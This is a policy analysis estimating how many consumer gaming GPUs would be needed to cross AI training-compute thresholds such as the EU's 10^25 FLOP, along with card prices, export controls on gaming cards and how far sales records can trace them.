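Most of this is a standard way to measure training compute, rearranged to give the number of chips. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, uses the original version to check its models against the EU threshold:

C = N × L × H × U,

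where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the rated speed of one chip and U the utilization. In one training stage, 16 B200s ran for 10,674 seconds. With a rated speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30 percent, that comes to 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP.

Scattered machines need two more terms, one for the hours they spend offline and one for the computation that distributed training wastes.

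| Term | Base value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act |
| Rated speed | 165 TFLOP/s | RTX 4090, multiplying in 16 bits and adding in 32 |
| Utilization | 30% | Common assumption for data centers |
| Share of time online | 60% | Anderson's figure for desktop PCs |
| Run length | 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) | Same as in the H100 calculations above |
| Penalty | 6 | Epoch AI's extrapolation to 10,000 nodes |

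The 30 percent utilization is probably generous for home PCs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40 percent in a data center, but warns that assigning a job to randomly chosen machines in a 512-GPU cluster can slow it by a factor of two to three. Epoch AI assumes 30 percent for one of today's largest AI sites, and Covenant-72B reached only about 20 percent on B200 servers connected over the internet.

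Even a developer's figures for its own hardware can be hard to reconcile. *Thomson* reports that its largest model took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and about 88,000 B200-hours, which implies a utilization of 65 percent. That would be remarkably high for 16-bit training, so some of the work may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

### One case, step by step

Suppose first that every card is an RTX 4090 that never switches off, and that training on many machines wastes nothing. In 90 days, one card performs

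165 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3.85 × 10^20 FLOP.

Dividing 10^25 by that gives about 26,000 cards.

The penalty under Epoch AI's rule grows with the number of copies of the model. This makes the calculation slightly circular, because a higher penalty requires more cards and more cards mean more copies. If 16 cards share each copy, the penalty works out to 6. The run then needs 156,000 cards, which hold about 9,750 copies, close to the 10,000 for which the rule gives a factor of 6.

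Finally, the cards are online only 60 percent of the time. Keeping 156,000 at work therefore takes 156,000 ÷ 0.6 = 260,000 enrolled cards.

| Step | Multiplies the count by | Cards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always online, no penalty | – | 26,000 |
| Penalty of 6 | 6 | 156,000 |
| Online 60% of the time | 1.67 | 260,000 |

The penalty does not affect when a run crosses the legal threshold, because the EU's rule counts the computation used for training, however inefficient. A run on 26,000 cards operating continuously, or on 43,000 cards online 60 percent of the time, would reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and fall under the rule even if the resulting model was poor. The larger count of 260,000 matters because legislators chose training compute as a proxy for what a model can do.

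One outside estimate suggests that these counts are too high. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that data-center GPUs would be about three times as fast as consumer GPUs at training large models in 2025. The H100 has six times the rated speed used here for the RTX 4090, so a ratio of three would halve every RTX 4090 count. The difference may come from the choice of rating, since an RTX 4090 runs at about 330 TFLOP/s, a third of the H100's speed, if it also keeps its sums in 16 bits.

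### Counts for each threshold

The next table repeats the calculation for a high-end card, a mid-range card and a common older one. The RTX 5070 is rated at 61.7 TFLOP/s and the RTX 3060, from 2021, at 25.5. The penalty is 6 for all three cards.

| Threshold | Card | Cards to perform the FLOP | Cards for data-center quality | Share of 200 million desktop cards | Multiple of 118,000 enrolled cards |
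| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 (proposed ban) | RTX 4090 | 4,300 | 26,000 | 0.013% | 0.2 |
| 10^24 | RTX 5070 | 12,000 | 69,000 | 0.035% | 0.6 |
| 10^24 | RTX 3060 | 28,000 | 170,000 | 0.08% | 1.4 |
| 10^25 (EU) | RTX 4090 | 43,000 | 260,000 | 0.13% | 2.2 |
| 10^25 | RTX 5070 | 120,000 | 690,000 | 0.35% | 5.9 |
| 10^25 | RTX 3060 | 280,000 | 1.7 million | 0.84% | 14 |
| 10^26 (California, New York) | RTX 4090 | 430,000 | 2.6 million | 1.3% | 22 |
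| 10^26 | RTX 5070 | 1.2 million | 6.9 million | 3.5% | 59 |
| 10^26 | RTX 3060 | 2.8 million | 17 million | 8.4% | 140 |

(All counts assume that cards are online 60 percent of the time. The last two columns refer to the count for data-center quality. Dividing them by six gives the figures for merely performing the FLOP.)

The shares of all desktop cards look small partly because each divides the number of cards needed of one model by the number of cards of every model in use. If Valve's July 2026 survey is representative of all 200 million cards, the world has about 15 million RTX 5070s, 16 million RTX 3060s and at most 3 million RTX 4090s. Matching a 10^26 FLOP data-center run would then take nearly half of all RTX 5070s, most of the RTX 4090s, or more RTX 3060s than exist.

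A fixed penalty also makes the smallest threshold look too hard to reach and the largest too easy. Under Epoch AI's rule, with 16 RTX 4090s per copy, the penalty would be about 3.4 for 10^24 FLOP and 10.5 for 10^26. The number of RTX 4090s needed would become 15,000 for the smaller threshold and 4.5 million for the larger, which is more than the number in use.

A real pool would be a mixture. The middle recruitment case has the rated speed of 3,000 H100s after subtracting hours offline and lost work. At 30 percent utilization, it would perform

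3,000 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP

in 90 days. It would pass the proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks and the EU threshold in about 130 days, but would need more than three and a half years to reach 10^26. With a penalty of 6, the model that crossed the EU threshold would be about as good as one that a data center trained with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Which assumptions matter most

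The table below changes one assumption at a time in the worked case of 260,000 RTX 4090s.

| Assumption | Range | Cards needed | Largest count ÷ smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | 2 to 10 | 87,000 to 430,000 | 5.0 |
| Run length | 137 to 45 days | 170,000 to 520,000 | 3.0 |
| Utilization | 50% to 20% | 160,000 to 390,000 | 2.5 |
| Share of time online | 68% to 33% | 230,000 to 470,000 | 2.1 |

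The estimate depends most on the penalty, which is also the assumption with the least evidence. The run would need 30,000 cards if all four assumptions were favorable and 2.4 million if all four were unfavorable, though neither extreme is likely.

The organizer can choose the run length, within limits. Epoch AI finds that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a run can last too long to be worthwhile, because a competitor can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, applies an earlier Epoch AI formula to this problem:

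longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware efficiency + growth rate of algorithms + growth rate of spending).

At current growth rates, the limit on training time is about 137 days. Volunteers who don't mind being overtaken could train for a year, which would reduce the number of cards needed to 64,000. However, if machines stay for an average of 91 days, as they did with SETI@home, the project would have to replace its whole pool about four times during that year.

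Reaching the threshold takes 6.5 times as many RTX 3060s as RTX 4090s, so the choice of card changes the count slightly more than the penalty does. But this difference comes from known specifications, so it adds little uncertainty once somebody knows which cards are in the pool.

Recruitment, which the formula leaves out, matters more than any of its terms. At 30 percent utilization, the high recruitment case would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a week, while the low case would take 18 years.

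### Why the counts are minimums

The formula lets two slow cards replace one card that is twice as fast, but two cards with little memory can't always replace one with more. Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has 126 layers with about 3.2 billion parameters each. At 16 bytes per parameter, training one layer takes 51 GB, while even an RTX 5090 has only 32 GB. Moving the optimizer's data to the PC's main memory would lower this to about 13 GB, which still exceeds the 12 GB on an RTX 5070 or RTX 3060. Adding more of those cards wouldn't help unless the organizer found a practical way to split single layers over the internet.

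Mixture-of-experts models are easier to divide among machines. Each layer has many separate blocks (experts) and uses only a few of them for each token. Epoch AI describes two research projects that place different experts on different machines, but it doesn't list either among the largest decentralized runs.

A smaller model would fit more easily but would waste much of the computation. At six operations per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, the best size for a 10^25 FLOP run is

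√(10^25 ÷ (6 × 20)) ≈ 2.9 × 10^11, or 290 billion parameters.

One copy of the model would need about 4,600 GB of memory before counting activations, or the combined memory of about 190 RTX 4090s or 390 RTX 5070s. Pluralis's volunteer run, the closest precedent, trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters.

The 16 RTX 4090s per copy in the worked case can hold a model of at most 24 billion parameters. Using even 10^25 FLOP on a model that size would take about 70 trillion training tokens, or 145 times the usual amount. Charles and colleagues found that distributed training still performed about as well relative to ordinary training with up to 16 times the usual amount of data, but they tested at most four copies. Their result also doesn't show that the extra data is as useful as a larger model would be. In Rahman's calculations, training on seven times the usual amount of data wastes more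 than a third of the compute, and training on 51 times wastes nearly 80 percent. Larger groups of cards would avoid this waste and keep the penalty lower, but each copy would then depend on a chain of about 200 homes.

The penalty could also be much larger than 6, because Epoch AI's rule is based on experiments with at most eight copies. Rahman uses a wider set of experiments, but his model's main efficiency factors are based on at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters. For 34 copies, his model gives an efficiency of 37 percent, equivalent to a penalty of 2.7, compared with 2.0 under Epoch AI's rule. His penalty is higher partly because he also counts losses from infrequent and compressed updates.

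Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each number of copies, but this method gave too optimistic a prediction of how the penalty changes with model size. The curves predict that four copies will do better than ordinary training in any model above about 4 billion parameters, but at 10 billion they still did slightly worse. For eight copies, the predicted crossover is at around 10 billion parameters, a size the researchers never tested with eight copies.

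### Crossing a threshold is not matching the frontier

The leading laboratories passed the EU threshold years ago. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4. It couldn't rule out that another 22 were too. For many of the 33, Epoch AI had to infer the compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

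| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Multiple of the EU threshold | RTX 4090s for the same quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 | 550,000 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 990,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 15 | 3.9 million |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 | 12 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 | 13 million |

(The last column uses the assumptions of the worked case, including the fixed penalty of 6.)

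Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, still had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary as of September 2026. Matching it would take more than four times the maximum number of RTX 4090s that could exist, or about a fifth of the combined computing power of all the world's gaming cards. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so there have probably been larger runs that would take even more cards to match. If frontier training compute kept growing about fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest runs would have reached around 4 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026, or 400 times the EU threshold.

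The gap in speed is just as large. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data center such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can train at an effective 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over nine hours, while the middle recruitment case would take 130 days.

The laboratories could perform much more computation by linking their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt network of data centers that performs 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. All the gaming cards in the world, running continuously for those 100 days at the same 30 percent utilization, would perform about half as much.

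Passing a legal threshold will become a weaker sign that a model is near the frontier as more models pass it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's dataset to pass the higher state threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If current trends continue, about 30 models will have passed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

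Two models with similar training compute can also differ greatly in ability. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer in March 2026 could have matched the original GPT-4, released three years earlier, with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B used 60 percent of that amount and scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, compared with the 86.4 percent OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Either the assumed rate is too high or Covenant-72B's developers lacked some of the methods and data that make such progress possible. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because the leading laboratories keep many of their training methods and much of their best data private.

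## Could one buyer amass enough consumer cards?

A single buyer with about $100 million could buy enough gaming cards to pass the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. An RTX 5090 is rated at 209.5 TFLOP/s, so at 30 percent utilization it performs about 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP in that time, and passing the threshold takes about 20,500 cards. Running them day and night in one building would avoid the need to recruit owners, the hours offline and the distributed-training penalty. By late 2026, however, gaming cards had become so expensive that anyone free to buy data-center chips would probably get more computing for the same money from them.

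### The IAPS study

The main analysis of this route is the IAPS study of consumer GPUs and US export controls. It apparently dates from 2024, since it recommends that Congress approve a budget request for fiscal year 2025. The study examines whether Chinese actors, who can't legally import the most advanced data-center chips, could stockpile high-end gaming cards instead, and what they could train with them. It simulates three scenarios through 2035.

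| Scenario | How the stockpiler gets cards | IAPS's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough not to provoke stricter controls | Likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly succeed and policy on gaming cards changes little |
| Massive investment | Very large legal imports, with broad access to the market | Implausible, because the US would react, but useful as an upper bound |
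| Improved enforcement | Legal imports with less access to the market, plus illicit trade | A test of what better policy could achieve |

The simulations estimate how many cards the stockpiler could acquire under each set of constraints. IAPS reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing to estimate how well those cards would train large models.

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could reduce the number by a factor of about three. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and offered three to six times as much rated speed per dollar. In actual training, IAPS expected data-center GPUs to go from about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 to five times as fast by 2035. A card that costs a tenth as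 much and trains a third as fast does more than three times as much training per dollar. If it trains a fifth as fast, it does twice as much. Neither figure includes the cost of electricity or the rest of the machine.

IAPS judged that such a stockpile could quickly replicate GPT-4 and, within five years, supply the compute it expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. If training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, 500,000 RTX 4090s at 30 percent utilization could do it in about ten days. IAPS didn't expect the stockpile to keep pace with the frontier, and thought it would probably have a fifth or less of the computing power of China's own AI chips.

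### A small cluster that worked

A group at Tsinghua University has since shown that gaming cards in one place can train a model efficiently, at least on a small scale. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 2 billion parameters trained from scratch on RTX 5090s. The group used 24 cards for the first phase and 96 for the second. The run took 17.6 days and processed 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22. The 96 cards equal about 20 H100s, so they would also exceed the treaty's cluster threshold.

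The cards reached about 73 percent utilization in the first phase, measured against a peak that mixes 8-bit and 16-bit speeds. This is far higher than the 30 percent assumed here, but Luo and colleagues had to work around several of Nvidia's restrictions. For example, Nvidia's standard driver prevents gaming cards from exchanging data directly. A modified driver raised the one-way speed between two cards from 31.5 to 56 GB per second.

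The model was also small enough that Luo and colleagues split it between only two cards in the first phase and four in the second. With 96 cards, the speed per card fell from 238 to 192 TFLOP/s, so four times as many cards did only 3.2 times as much work. If 192 TFLOP/s were possible in a much larger cluster, about 6,700 cards could reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days instead of 20,500. The experiment doesn't show that this is possible, because a model worth that much computation would have to be split between many more cards.

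### What the cards cost in 2026

The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in January 2025. *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists it at $4,288. By about September, it cost at least $5,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*). In October, the cheapest one in stock at the US retailer Best Buy cost $8,045 (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand*).

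The table converts these prices into the cost of one H100-equivalent. It adds an assumed $2,000 per gaming card for servers, power supplies and network connections. It also assumes five years of continuous use, with electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. For comparison, the table includes the University of Florida's $33 million system of 504 B200s, whose price already covers the servers.

| Hardware | Number per H100 | Hardware price | Server and network | Electricity | Five-year total |
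| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5090 at $1,999 | 4.7 | $9,400 | $9,400 | $17,800 | $36,700 |
| RTX 5090 at $5,000 | 4.7 | $23,600 | $9,400 | $17,800 | $50,900 |
| RTX 5090 at $8,045 | 4.7 | $38,000 | $9,400 | $17,800 | $65,300 |
| RTX 5080 at $1,256 | 8.8 | $11,000 | $17,600 | $20,800 | $49,400 |
| RTX 5070 at $629 | 16 | $10,100 | $32,100 | $26,300 | $68,500 |
| RTX PRO 6000 at $15,000 | 2.0 | $29,400 | $3,900 | $7,700 | $41,100 |
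| B200 in Florida's system | 0.4 | $26,200 | Included | $5,500 | $31,700 |

(Totals may differ slightly from the sum of the rounded parts. The B200's electricity includes its share of the surrounding equipment. The other rows count only the cards, which favors them.)

At its launch price, the RTX 5090 offered nearly three times as much rated speed per dollar as Florida's B200s, close to the bottom of IAPS's range. At $5,000 it offered only slightly more than the B200s, and at $8,045 it offered less. When server and electricity costs are included, the B200 is cheaper over five years for the same rated speed, even if the RTX 5090 is bought at its launch price.

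Cheaper gaming cards don't solve the problem, because matching one H100 takes 16 RTX 5070s, each of which needs its own server slot and adds to the electricity bill. The prices used for the RTX 5070 and 5080 also seem to predate the autumn's increases, so the totals for both cards are probably too low.

The cost of the surrounding equipment is the least certain number in the table, but the Tsinghua cluster suggests that $2,000 per card isn't too high. Luo and colleagues put the cost of an eight-card server at about $1,763 a month, which includes electricity and the cost of the hardware spread over five years. That comes to about $62,000 per H100-equivalent.

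They nevertheless found the RTX 5090 about 2.7 times as cost-effective as an H200, because they compared the cost of owning a 5090 with the price of renting an H200 at $4 an hour. A rental price also has to cover the provider's building, staff and profit. The comparison is still fair for a laboratory that can't afford its own data-center servers, and renting can make sense for a short run.

Gaming cards look better for a buyer in China. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips*, reported black-market prices of $1.1 million for Blackwell hardware, double the original cost. If that bought a server with eight B200s or B300s, an H100-equivalent cost about $55,000 before electricity. The Tsinghua group pays roughly the same per H100-equivalent for its gaming cards, so the export controls may be the main reason such clusters make financial sense there.

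A buyer who needed the cards for only a few months could resell them afterward and, in a rising market like that of 2026, might recover much of the purchase price. Gaming cards would have an advantage here because they have many potential buyers.

### Memory and supply

The AI-driven memory shortage explains much of the price increase. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) tracked the lowest price of an in-stock card in ten countries and found in early November that prices had risen 35 percent in three months. Even the entry-level RTX 5050 rose from $310 to $420 in the United States between September and October.

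Nvidia also has a reason to make fewer RTX 5090s. Its professional RTX PRO 6000 uses the same chip design with more memory and sells for about $15,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production*. Two hardware leakers claimed in October that all further supplies of the chip would go into professional cards, but Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. If they're right, shops and distributors would still have some stock, but a large buyer might soon be unable to order new RTX 5090s.

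Rumors of production cuts warrant some caution. Kundu (2026), in *Nvidia is reportedly cutting RTX 50-series production to focus on AI demand*, relayed a claim that Nvidia would cut output by 15 to 20 percent through at least the third quarter. UA.NEWS's *Nvidia will cut production of graphics processors for gaming graphics cards* (2026) reported cuts in RTX 50 shipments of 30 to 40 percent in the first half of the year and another 20 to 30 percent from November through January. But total shipments of graphics boards rose to 12.5 million in the second quarter, and Nvidia's share hardly changed. Either the earlier cuts were smaller than reported, or older models and existing stock offset them.

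Peddie found that sales of high-end cards jumped that quarter even as prices rose, and suggested that people were buying ahead of further increases. Some of the demand comes from AI companies, which VGC's *Nvidia has reportedly stopped producing RTX 5090 cards* (2026) describes as buying up the card and leaving PC owners without one.

### How large a purchase would disturb the market

The next table compares possible purchases with supply. Nobody publishes sales figures for the RTX 5090, but the Steam survey suggests that at most about 3 million cards were in use by July 2026, six quarters after launch. That is an average of at most about 500,000 a quarter, not counting cards that went to companies.

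| Training total in 90 days | RTX 5090s needed | Cost of the cards at $5,000 | Share of all boards shipped in Q3 2026 | Share of quarterly RTX 5090 supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2,050 | $10 million | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 20,500 | $102 million | 0.2% | 4% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 205,000 | $1.0 billion | 1.8% | 41% |

Even the largest purchase looks modest as a share of all graphics boards, but a buyer who wants the fastest model is competing for a small part of that market. Quarterly shipments of all boards fell by 1.3 million from the second to the third quarter of 2026, several times as many cards as a run of 10^26 FLOP would need.

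An order for 2,050 cards would probably have no visible effect. Distributors would notice an order for 20,500 in one quarter, and prices might rise somewhat. An order for 205,000 would leave shops without cards. Shortages would probably begin around 50,000 cards a quarter, a tenth of the estimated supply, though this is a guess. In late 2026, with retailers already running out, a much smaller order might cause shortages.

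A buyer could amass a large stockpile more easily by buying slowly. One million cards over ten years is 25,000 a quarter, which fits IAPS's view that a patient stockpiler could gather very large numbers. But the oldest cards would wear out or become obsolete before the buying ended. If cards last five years and the buyer acquires them at a steady rate, only half of the million would still be in use at the end.

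A stockpile also becomes easier to find as it grows, because it draws more power. Running 20,500 RTX 5090s at full power takes almost 12 megawatts for the cards alone, about three times what B200s with the same total speed would need, including all their surrounding equipment.

### How export rules treat gaming cards

US export rules limit where the fastest gaming cards can go, but not how many a buyer in the United States can own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, first imposed sweeping controls on AI chips in October 2022. A year later it tightened them and began requiring permission to export certain consumer GPUs to China, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2024).

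The rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's rated speed in TFLOP/s by the number of bits in each value. BIS uses whichever precision gives the highest score. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) gives the limit for consumer GPUs as 4,800. For an RTX 4090 with sums kept in 16 bits, the score is

330 TFLOP/s × 16 bits = 5,280.

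The lower figure of 165 TFLOP/s is for sums kept in 32 bits.

| Chip | TPP | Above 4,800? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5080 | 3,600 | No |
| RTX 4090D | 4,700 | No |
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | Yes |

The RTX 4090 was the top gaming card when the limit took effect. The Star's *Nvidia’s top gamer graphics card caught up in US-China trade war* reported that its price on the Chinese marketplace Taobao reached 29,000 yuan ($3,970), compared with a list price of $1,599. Nvidia responded to the limit with the slightly slower RTX 4090D, which stays just below it.

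According to IAPS, high-end gaming cards scoring above the limit could still qualify for an exception, at BIS's discretion, because they were not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". IAPS recommended keeping this distinction for now, since chip designers could get around most purely technical limits. But it wanted BIS to refuse the exception to companies on US blacklists and for any future card well suited to large AI workloads.

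Nvidia's more recent model for China, the RTX 5090 D V2, has 24 GB of memory instead of the standard RTX 5090's 32 GB, and a narrower connection to that memory, according to Telepolis.pl's *Chiny zatrzasnęły drzwi. Najbardziej ucierpi na tym NVIDIA*. The cut was meant to make the card less attractive to AI companies, but Chinese workshops soon offered to move the chip to a new board with up to 48 GB.

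Since then, the obstacles have come from Beijing as well as Washington. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese customs added the RTX 5090 D v2 to a list of banned goods on May 15, 2026. The following month, the card maker Colorful said that China had never banned it (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). Colorful was still raising the card's list price in November, which suggests that it remained on sale.

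The US loosened its export policy on some data-center chips in January 2026. Chips like the H200 still need a license for China, but BIS may now consider applications case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Fenwick's *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* gives the limits as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB per second. An RTX 5090 is well below both. The change may still do little for gaming cards. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) interprets the accompanying export tax as pointing only to the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

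Some American shops have started checking buyers. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) reports that the retailer also asks buyers to declare that they won't export the card. The declaration follows federal guidance but doesn't appear to be a legal requirement.

### Nvidia's license terms

Nvidia's driver license for consumer GPUs prohibits their use in data centers. The license is a private contract, so enforcing it is up to Nvidia. IAPS recommended that GPU makers also void the warranty on cards they suspect are in data centers in countries of concern, and refuse software updates and support to the owners.

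The license seems to have affected public rental more than private clusters. Luo and colleagues found no widely available public rental service for the RTX 5090 and attribute this to Nvidia's license. But some private providers confirmed that they charged about as much as the group's own cards cost. The terms are less of a risk for a buyer who needs no outside customers, but that buyer would still risk losing support for a very large investment.

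### How the IAPS forecasts have held up

IAPS expected the speed gap between data-center and gaming GPUs to widen, and by rated speed it has. An H100 is six times as fast as an RTX 4090, and a B200 is about eleven times as fast as an RTX 5090. The gap may be growing faster than IAPS forecast, but its figures are for actual training, so they aren't directly comparable with these ratios.

The prediction that a stockpile would fall short of the frontier also looks sound. At 30 percent utilization, 500,000 RTX 4090s could perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training took in about eight months. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which may be the current frontier, would take them five years. The GPT-5 forecast is harder to judge because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute that model used.

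IAPS thought the decision to stockpile would depend largely on the alternatives, including China's own chips and smuggled ones. Smuggling has turned out to be very large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, equal in rated speed to 4 million RTX 4090s.

Legal imports could add even more. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the maximum H200 sales allowed under the new US policy would raise China's total processing power by over 250 percent relative to its projected 2026 level. But as of May 2026, Beijing was still refusing to let its AI companies buy H200s and was steering them toward domestic chips.

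## What do sales records reveal about where the cards are?

Sales records give a fair idea of how many gaming cards the world has bought, and an investigator with legal powers can often use them to find a bulk buyer. They seldom show who owns a particular card today. The records for one card are spread over four or five companies, usually in several countries, and after a single cash sale they no longer show who has it. The public totals also became less useful in May 2026, when Nvidia stopped reporting its gaming revenue separately.

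### One card, from Nvidia to its second owner

An RTX 5070 starts as a chip that Nvidia sells to a board maker, such as Asus or MSI. The board maker mounts the chip on a circuit board with memory and a cooler, and gives the finished card a serial number. In its report for the quarter ending in April 2026, Nvidia (2026) counts board makers among its "direct customers", along with distributors, PC makers and system integrators (companies that assemble complete machines).

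Anyone who buys from one of those companies is an "indirect customer". Nvidia's examples are cloud companies, AI developers, other businesses and public bodies. It estimates its revenue from these customers using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. Households are further down the supply chain, and Nvidia has no invoice for them unless they buy directly from Nvidia.

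The board maker sells the card to a distributor, which sells it to a shop or a system integrator. The invoices for these sales list the model, the quantity and the buying company. Many, but not all, sellers also scan serial numbers to handle returns and spot stolen goods.

A shop's record of the first owner depends on how the graphics card is sold. An online order includes a name and a delivery address. A debit or credit card payment in a shop leaves a bank record, though the shop may not be able to connect it to a name. A cash sale may leave only the model, the price and the time. If the graphics card is sold inside a finished PC, the invoice may not list it separately.

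| Sale | Usual record | Who holds it | Can a government get it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia to board maker | Chip model, quantity, company | Both companies | Yes, from Nvidia in the United States |
| Board maker to distributor | Card model, quantity, company, often serial numbers | Both companies, often in Asia | Yes, but a foreign government may need local help |
| Distributor to shop or system integrator | The same | Both companies | Yes, with a legal demand |
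| Shop to first owner | Model and price, plus name and address for online orders | Shop, payment company, courier | Usually for a suspect, with more difficulty for all buyers |
| First owner to second-hand buyer | Account details and messages if a marketplace handles the sale | Marketplace, if there is one | Only if somebody kept a record |

Tax and trade laws mostly determine how long companies keep sales records. US rules require importers and exporters to keep theirs for five years. Britain generally requires businesses to keep tax records for six years, and Germany requires them to keep invoices for eight. European privacy law, however, requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Many cards stay in use after their records are gone. A five-year rule, for example, no longer covers cards sold before late 2021, many of which are still in use.

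Even complete records are hard to join. If each of the five sales in the table had a 90 percent chance of leaving a usable serial number and buyer, an investigator could follow only 59 percent of cards (0.9^5) to the second owner. The real share is probably much lower, because the last two sales are the least likely to leave those details.

American tax authorities, export investigators and prosecutors can demand business records from companies in the United States, but they need cooperation to get them from a board maker in Taiwan or a distributor in Hong Kong. A demand for every customer's name is also harder to justify than a demand for records on a suspect. In 2017 a US court ordered the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to give the tax authorities records on about 14,000 customers. By then the authorities had narrowed a much broader request to accounts with at least $20,000 in transactions.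 A similar threshold would exclude somebody who bought only one RTX 5070, which costs about $629.

### Shipped is not the same as sold

Most public figures on graphics cards measure sell-in, the number of units that manufacturers ship to distributors and shops. Sell-through is the number that final buyers take home. The two are related by

sell-through = sell-in − growth in unsold stock.

JPR's figures for graphics boards measure sell-in, the number of boards shipped to distributors and shops. If, for example, those sellers had added 1 million boards to their stock in the second quarter of 2026 and sold off 1 million in the third, sales to final buyers would have risen from 11.5 million to 12.2 million, even though shipments fell from 12.5 million to 11.2 million.

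Unsold boards in the sales channel matter a great deal for anyone trying to spot an unusual purchase in a single quarter, but much less for an estimate of the total stock. Sellers can't accumulate them indefinitely, and even three months of shipments would be about 11 million boards, or 6 percent of the 200 million estimated to be in use.

### The end of Nvidia's gaming series

Until January 2026, Nvidia published a revenue figure for gaming. According to Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), the last annual total was $16.0 billion, up from $11.4 billion the year before. This figure was the closest public measure of graphics card sales by the largest maker, although it also included chips for game consoles.

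In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on May 20, finance chief Colette Kress announced that the company now divides its revenue into Data Center and Edge Computing. Edge Computing combines PCs and consoles with workstations, robots, cars and equipment for mobile phone networks. Kress said the change better reflected what would drive Nvidia's growth. When an analyst asked about the reasoning, chief executive Jensen Huang said the company wanted investors to understand its business better.

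For consumer hardware, the change has the opposite effect. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) continues the old chart under the label "Gaming, devices, automotive", which now covers everything outside data centers. Anyone who reads that line as gaming revenue will overestimate how much NVIDIA earns from gaming.

Nvidia also still reports an older series, its results for two operating segments. In its filing for the quarter ending in July, Nvidia (2026) defines the Graphics segment as GeForce cards for gaming and PCs plus RTX cards for professional workstations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives figures for the newest quarter.

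| Period ending | Gaming | Everything outside data centers | Graphics segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 (year) | $10.4 billion | $13.4 billion | $13.5 billion |
| January 2025 (year) | $11.4 billion | $15.3 billion | $14.3 billion |
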